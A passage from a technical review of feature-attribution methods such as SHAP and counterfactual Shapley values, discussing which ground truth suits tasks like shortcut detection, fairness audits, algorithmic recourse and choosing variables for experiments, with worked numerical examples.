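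### Explaining why one outcome happened

Even the correct average effect may not explain a single case. *Causal Explanations through Counterfactual Variable Attributions* (Lee, Plecko and Bareinboim, 2025) gives the example of Alice, who gets a flu shot and still catches the flu. Suppose 91% of people would get the flu without the shot and 1% with it, and 10% of people get the shot. The do-Shapley value of Alice's shot is then 0.9 × (0.01 − 0.91) = −0.81, which correctly describes the average benefit. But if the shot never causes flu, Alice must be one of the few people who would have caught it either way, so the shot made no difference to her.

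Lee and colleagues propose counterfactual Shapley values, which are based on what would have happened to this particular person if their features had been different. These values give Alice's shot a score of zero. They prove that a feature scores zero if it could not have affected the outcome, and that a feature that did affect it gets a nonzero score, except in rare cases where its effects cancel. They also prove that an unusual cause counts for more than a normal one, so lightning explains a forest fire better than oxygen does.

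The conclusion about Alice depends on the assumption that the shot never causes flu. Without that assumption, even a perfect randomised trial would not settle the question. The same 91% and 1% could arise if the shot protected everyone except the 1% of people in whom it caused flu, none of whom would otherwise have caught it. In that case, Alice's illness would be entirely due to the shot.

Ordinary observational data are even less informative. Lee and colleagues prove that, for binary variables, such data carry no information about counterfactual Shapley values without causal assumptions. Flaxman and colleagues, citing a May 2026 version of the report, describe the theorem more broadly, as showing that no method can meet all the requirements for an explanation without causal assumptions. The 2025 theorem covers only counterfactual Shapley values, and LiNGAM can still recover average effects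 from observational data where its assumptions hold.

### A failure of SHAP or the wrong question?

SHAP explains the output of a fitted model, and Janzing and colleagues defend the marginal rule on those terms. The evidence suggests that SHAP's scores of 0.34 to 0.64 result from testing it on a different question, which features cause the outcome, rather than from a poor choice of SHAP variant or bad estimates of the Shapley values.

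Flaxman and colleagues tried three variants of SHAP on five families of systems and got similar results from all of them. Even having the true causal equations did not help much when a method explained the model's prediction rather than the outcome. Of two methods given those equations, Causal Shapley values, which explain the model's output, had correlations of 0.52 to 0.77 with the true effects, while do-Shapley values, which explain the outcome, had correlations of 0.94 to 0.98.

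An exact description of a model can score badly against the true effects too. A regression's coefficients are an exact description of how its output responds to each input, but in linear systems with five features, their correlation with the true effects was only 0.44.

The low scores are good evidence against using SHAP to choose which variables to change, especially since plain correlation did at least as well in every simulated setting and needs no model. They are not evidence that SHAP is bad at explaining a model's predictions, which is its purpose. Flaxman and colleagues similarly present their comparison as a measure of the gap between predictive and causal importance.

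In the structure where Y causes X₁, the model can predict Y only by using X₁. A SHAP score of zero for X₁ would have been perfect by the benchmark's standard, because X₁ does not cause Y, but it would have been wrong about how the model makes its predictions.

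## Which ground truth suits which task?

Whether a feature caused by the target should score zero depends on what the user wants to know. Haufe and colleagues describe three people with different questions. A regulator wants to know whether sex or race unduly affects hiring decisions. A physician wants to know whether a clinical model relies on confounded features with no biological relevance. A developer wants to know which inputs the model doesn't use. Haufe and colleagues conclude that no single explanation can answer all three questions.

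The table lists five common tasks, each phrased as a question with a correct answer. The symbol f stands for the model's output, Y for the real outcome, x for the features of one case, and a for an action.

| Task | Question | Ground truth |
|---|---|---|
| Find a shortcut | Does f(image with the mark) differ from f(image without it), and will the mark still predict Y where the model is used? | Model reliance, plus the mark's association with Y in use |
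| Audit a protected attribute A | Does f(x, A = 1) differ from f(x, A = 0)? Or does E[f \| A = 1] differ from E[f \| A = 0]? | Model reliance for the first question, association with the output for the second |
| Advise how to change a decision | What is the cheapest a that moves f past the threshold, counting its effects on other features? | Causal effect on the model's output |
| Advise how to change the outcome | What is the cheapest a that makes P(Y = 1 \| do(a), x) high enough? | Causal effect on the outcome |
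| Choose variables for an experiment | For which Xⱼ does E[Y \| do(Xⱼ = v)] change with v? | Causal effect on the outcome |

### Finding a shortcut

A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in the training data but may not predict it where people use the model. Planted-signal benchmarks suit the task of detecting shortcuts if the designer has checked that the network uses the planted signal.

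The horse pictures with a copyright tag show how other ground truths mislead. The tag was associated with horses in the data regardless of the model, so a benchmark based on association would accept a high score for the tag even for the neural network that ignored it. A benchmark based on causes of the label would require a score of zero even for the classifier that depended on the tag, because adding a tag to a picture does not put a horse in it.

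Reliance alone doesn't prove that a feature is a shortcut. A network may use a watermark's pixels to subtract the watermark from the animal underneath, which is harmless. But if accuracy falls on test pictures where the mark is equally common in every class, the network was using the mark as a sign of the label.

### Auditing a protected attribute

In the earlier hiring example, the test's wording favours one of two equally able groups. If the group with A = 1 gets five extra points, the test score is T = ability + 5A. An employer could use either of two models.

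| Model | Change in output when an auditor changes A from 0 to 1 in the record | Average output for A = 1 minus average for A = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| T − 5A | −5 | 0 |
| T | 0 | 5 |

An auditor who tests only for reliance would reject the first model and pass the second, although only the second keeps the unfair advantage.

The auditor has to settle which rule applies before choosing a method. If the rule forbids any use of the attribute, the model's reliance on it is still the right ground truth, and the first model breaks the rule. If the rule concerns unequal results, the auditor should compare results between the groups. A difference does not prove unfairness, since it may reflect a real difference in experience or training.

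### Can an attribution answer a question about the model?

SHAP and Integrated Gradients may not be safe choices even when a question concerns only the model. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024), in *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution*, examined this by framing such questions as hypothesis tests. For example, a user sees the attribution and has to decide whether a small increase in a feature raises or lowers the model's output.

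The user's specificity is the chance of accepting the first hypothesis when it is true, and the sensitivity is the chance of accepting the second when it is true. Each is the lowest such chance over all the models that fit the relevant hypothesis. A user who ignores the attribution and flips a coin scores ½ on each, for a total of 1, so a useful attribution should allow a higher total.

The theorem covers methods with two properties:

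- **Complete:** the scores add up to f(x) − E[f(X′)], where X′ is drawn from a baseline distribution. For Integrated Gradients, the baseline is usually a single value.
- **Linear:** the scores for a weighted sum of two models are the same weighted sum of their separate scores.

SHAP and Integrated Gradients are both complete and linear. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that for moderately rich model classes, such as neural networks, methods with these properties can do no better than guessing on some tasks. These include describing how a model behaves near one case, identifying spurious features and advising people how to change a decision.

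A model with one feature is enough to show why, because completeness alone then determines the score. The table gives the outputs of three models, which are linear between the listed points.

| Model | x = 0 | x = 2 | x = 3 | x = 4 | x = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 6 |
| B | 0 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 6 |
| C | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 6 |

If the baseline values are spread evenly from 0 to 6, each model's average output is 3. At x = 3, SHAP therefore gives a score of 3 − 3 = 0 for all three models, and Integrated Gradients with a baseline of 0 gives 3 − 0 = 3. But raising x to 4 raises A's output, lowers B's and leaves C's unchanged.

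Suppose a user who sees this score answers "the output will rise" with probability p and "it will fall" otherwise. The user is right about A with probability p and about B with probability 1 − p, so the two probabilities always add up to 1. The example extends to many features because, if a model adds up a separate curve for each feature, marginal SHAP and Integrated Gradients score each feature as if its curve were the whole model.

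Bilodeau and colleagues also found that SHAP and Integrated Gradients often did little better than guessing in experiments with neural networks trained on real data. They propose defining the task and then querying the model directly instead. In the example, running each model once at x = 4 answers the question. If the user would accept any value within a range, and a tenth of that range gives the desired output, 44 randomly chosen values will all fall outside that tenth less than 1% of the time.

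A defender of SHAP or Integrated Gradients can reject several of the theorem's assumptions:

- **Any model in the class is possible.** If the user knows that the model is linear, a SHAP score of 4 for a value 2 units above average reveals a slope of 2. The experiments suggest that trained networks are often not so simple.
- **The baseline extends beyond the neighbourhood in question.** With a baseline of 4 instead of 0, Integrated Gradients would give −1 for A, 1 for B and 0 for C, which tells them apart.
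- **The user sees the scores for only one case.** SHAP scores for many values of x would trace each model's curve, although computing them means querying the model many times.
- **The scores should predict the effect of small changes.** Both methods divide up the difference between an output and a baseline, and they do that correctly for all three models.

The last reply is sound, but it concedes that the scores don't answer the questions in the hypothesis tests.

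Direct queries have a limit too, because the user has to know what to change. A 224 by 224 image has about 50,000 pixels, and an artefact could be almost any group of them. Attributions can still suggest which group to test.

### Advising a person how to change a decision

Researchers call advice on reversing an unfavourable decision algorithmic recourse. Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse*, give the example of a lender that approves a loan if

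salary + 5 × bank balance ≥ $225,000.

An applicant with a salary of $75,000 and a balance of $25,000 reaches only $200,000. If only one input changes, approval requires either a balance $5,000 higher or a salary $25,000 higher. But in this example people save 30% of their salary, so a raise of $10,000 also adds $3,000 to the balance. The total becomes 85,000 + 5 × 28,000 = $225,000, and the lender approves the loan. The raise calculated from model reliance is therefore two and a half times as large as necessary.

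Ignoring such effects can also produce advice that fails. A model might predict a better rice harvest at a higher altitude if the temperature stays the same. But moving the field uphill also makes it colder, so the predicted harvest may not improve.

Causal advice requires knowing how the features affect one another. Karimi, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2020), in *Algorithmic recourse under imperfect causal knowledge*, prove that if an action affects other features, nobody can in general guarantee its result without the true equations relating the features, whatever the amount or type of data. This is because, as in the flu-shot example, even a perfect randomised trial may not show what an action would do for a particular person.

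They also tested advice in a simulated loan system with seven variables, using the correct causal graph but estimating the equations. When the lender used logistic regression, advice based on fitted linear equations worked for 19% of applicants. Averaging over many plausible equations raised this to 100%, and the changes applicants had to make were on average about 14% larger than with the true equations.

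The causal graph is usually uncertain as well. *Robust Recourse under Causal Graph Ambiguity* (Li, Sinnott and colleagues, 2026) describes a mortgage applicant for whom the data cannot show whether savings reduce debt or debt prevents saving. The lowest-effort action under each graph fails under the other. Changing both savings and debt takes slightly more effort but works under both graphs.

Such a compromise is not always available. In a simulation with 20 variables, Li and colleagues found an action that seemed to work under every candidate graph for 341 of 1,000 people, and it worked for 251 of them (74%). When they allowed the action to fail under some graphs, they could advise 436 people, but the advice worked for 184 (42%).

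### Advising how to change the real outcome

Advice can change a model's decision without improving the outcome the model predicts. *Improvement-Focused Causal Recourse (ICR)* (König, Freiesleben and Grosse-Wentrup, 2022) gives the example of a hospital that uses a model to turn away visitors who probably have Covid. A visitor who takes cough drops has fewer symptoms and may get in, but is just as likely to be infected. The causal effect on the model's output is the right ground truth for changing the decision, but it is misleading when the goal is to reduce the visitor's risk of infection.

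König and colleagues instead look for actions that make P(Y = 1 | do(a), x) high enough, where Y = 1 is the desired outcome. These actions must change causes of Y. In a simulation of hiring programmers, the usual recourse methods only advised applicants to improve their GitHub profiles, for example by adding more commits, which left them as unqualified as before. The new method advised them to get a degree or gain experience. Following this advice took more effort, but the advice was much more likely to remain valid when the employer retrained the model.

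Real improvement also makes acceptance likely if the model's prediction reflects it. König and colleagues prove that if an action leads to the desired outcome with probability γ and the decision threshold is t, a suitably accurate model accepts the person with probability at least (γ − t)/(1 − t). For γ = 0.95 and t = 0.5, this lower bound is 90%.

Advice that games a model can stop working if enough people follow it. In *The Role of Causality in Algorithmic Recourse*, Avasarala, Gupta and colleagues (2026) give the example of people who open dummy credit-card accounts to raise their credit scores. If enough people do this, the number of accounts becomes a weaker predictor of repayment. A retrained model will then give it less weight, and opening accounts will no longer help. *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations* (2025) traces this problem to variables that are effects of the target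 and shows that avoiding them can guarantee that advice remains valid.

However, advice about the outcome doesn't help someone who wants to contest a decision. König and colleagues describe a person refused entry to an event because the model associates their country of origin with Covid. Advice to get vaccinated might lower the person's risk, but it would hide the reason for the refusal. To challenge it, the person needs to know that the model would have decided differently for another country. *A Causal Perspective on Meaningful and Robust Algorithmic Recourse* (2021) likewise treats auditing a model and giving recourse as separate goals.

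König's method requires at least a known causal graph and no hidden confounders, and advice tailored to one individual requires the full equations. Observational data are rarely enough to establish these, so the limits that Karimi and colleagues found for decisions apply to outcomes too.

### Choosing variables for an experiment

A biologist who wants to raise production of a protein has to decide which genes to alter. The correct answer is the genes that affect its production, but the experiment is run to find them, so an attribution can only help draw up a shortlist of genes to test.

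Under the conditions that Cheng and colleagues set out, a biologist can get that list from a model's response to its inputs. One condition is that no feature is an effect of the outcome, which is often easy to check. If the features are 1,000 genes and the outcome is a protein, the biologist has to rule out 1,000 possible effects of the protein on a gene, and general knowledge of biology may be enough. By comparison, putting the genes in causal order would mean judging about 500,000 pairs.

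But a list of the genes a model relies on can omit useful ones, because an accurate model may ignore a gene that affects the protein only through another gene. A list of the genes associated with the protein would include both.

Testing for association can also remove false candidates when a cause is missing from the data. Suppose the true cause was not measured, but one feature is an imperfect reading of it that also varies with laboratory temperature. The model then uses temperature as a suppressor, even though temperature is independent of the protein, so Cheng and colleagues' test of independence would remove it. The test does not remove candidates that correlate with the outcome through hidden common causes.

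A biologist with a large budget could reasonably shortlist every gene that meets either criterion, because a false candidate wastes one experiment, while an omitted cause may remain undiscovered.

### Define the problem first, or give one faithful account?

The tasks require different correct answers, which supports a proposal by Haufe and colleagues to define the problem before designing the method. Their process has six steps:

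1. Find out what information the users and other affected people need.
2. State these needs as formal problems and requirements.
3. Design methods that solve those problems.
4. Analyse mathematically whether the methods meet the requirements.
5. Test them on data with a suitable ground truth.
6. Improve other qualities, such as robustness.

Haufe and colleagues cite Karimi and colleagues' work on recourse as an example of the second step. Defining recourse formally made it possible to prove which causal knowledge it needs. But Haufe and colleagues also object that the solution may involve changing a symptom or a suppressor, which cannot improve the real outcome. No proof can show that a formal definition matches what people need, so they recommend interviews, questionnaires and panels from several disciplines.

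Other researchers look for one standard that applies to every task. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), which studies language models' explanations of their own answers, proposes the "task-agnostic principle" that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict the model's behaviour on related inputs. *Towards a Unified Framework for Evaluating Explanations* (2024) makes the weaker claim that an explanation needs a high level of faithfulness to be useful, though some contexts may not require perfect faithfulness.

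A shared account of the model is useful because the developer, the auditor and the person contesting a decision all need to know what the model does, and building and checking a separate method for each would take a lot of work. The principle that an attribution should help predict the model's behaviour on related inputs is also demanding. The single scores for models A, B and C would fail it, because they don't help an observer predict the output at x = 4.

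Faithfulness in a looser sense is not enough, because an explanation can be perfectly faithful and still contain no information beyond the prediction (*When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, 2025). For instance, a decision tree's gradient is zero almost everywhere, whichever features the tree uses, because its output is constant within each region. Measures of faithfulness rely on different interpretations of the scores, so Shanklin and colleagues want researchers to state and justify their interpretation for each use.

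Sarpong and Commey consider it usually ill-posed to ask which of two conflicting attributions is correct, because the answer depends on which axioms one prefers. That is true if the user has no particular question. But if the user wants to know what happens to model B's output when x rises from 3 to 4, the answer is the same whether or not one prefers popular axioms such as completeness and linearity.

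Even a perfect account of the model is not enough to show how changing a feature would affect the outcome. In the earlier example of two normally distributed variables with a correlation of 0.6, the best predictor of Y is 0.6X whether X causes Y or Y causes X. Any faithful account of the model is therefore the same in both cases, but changing X changes Y only if X causes Y.
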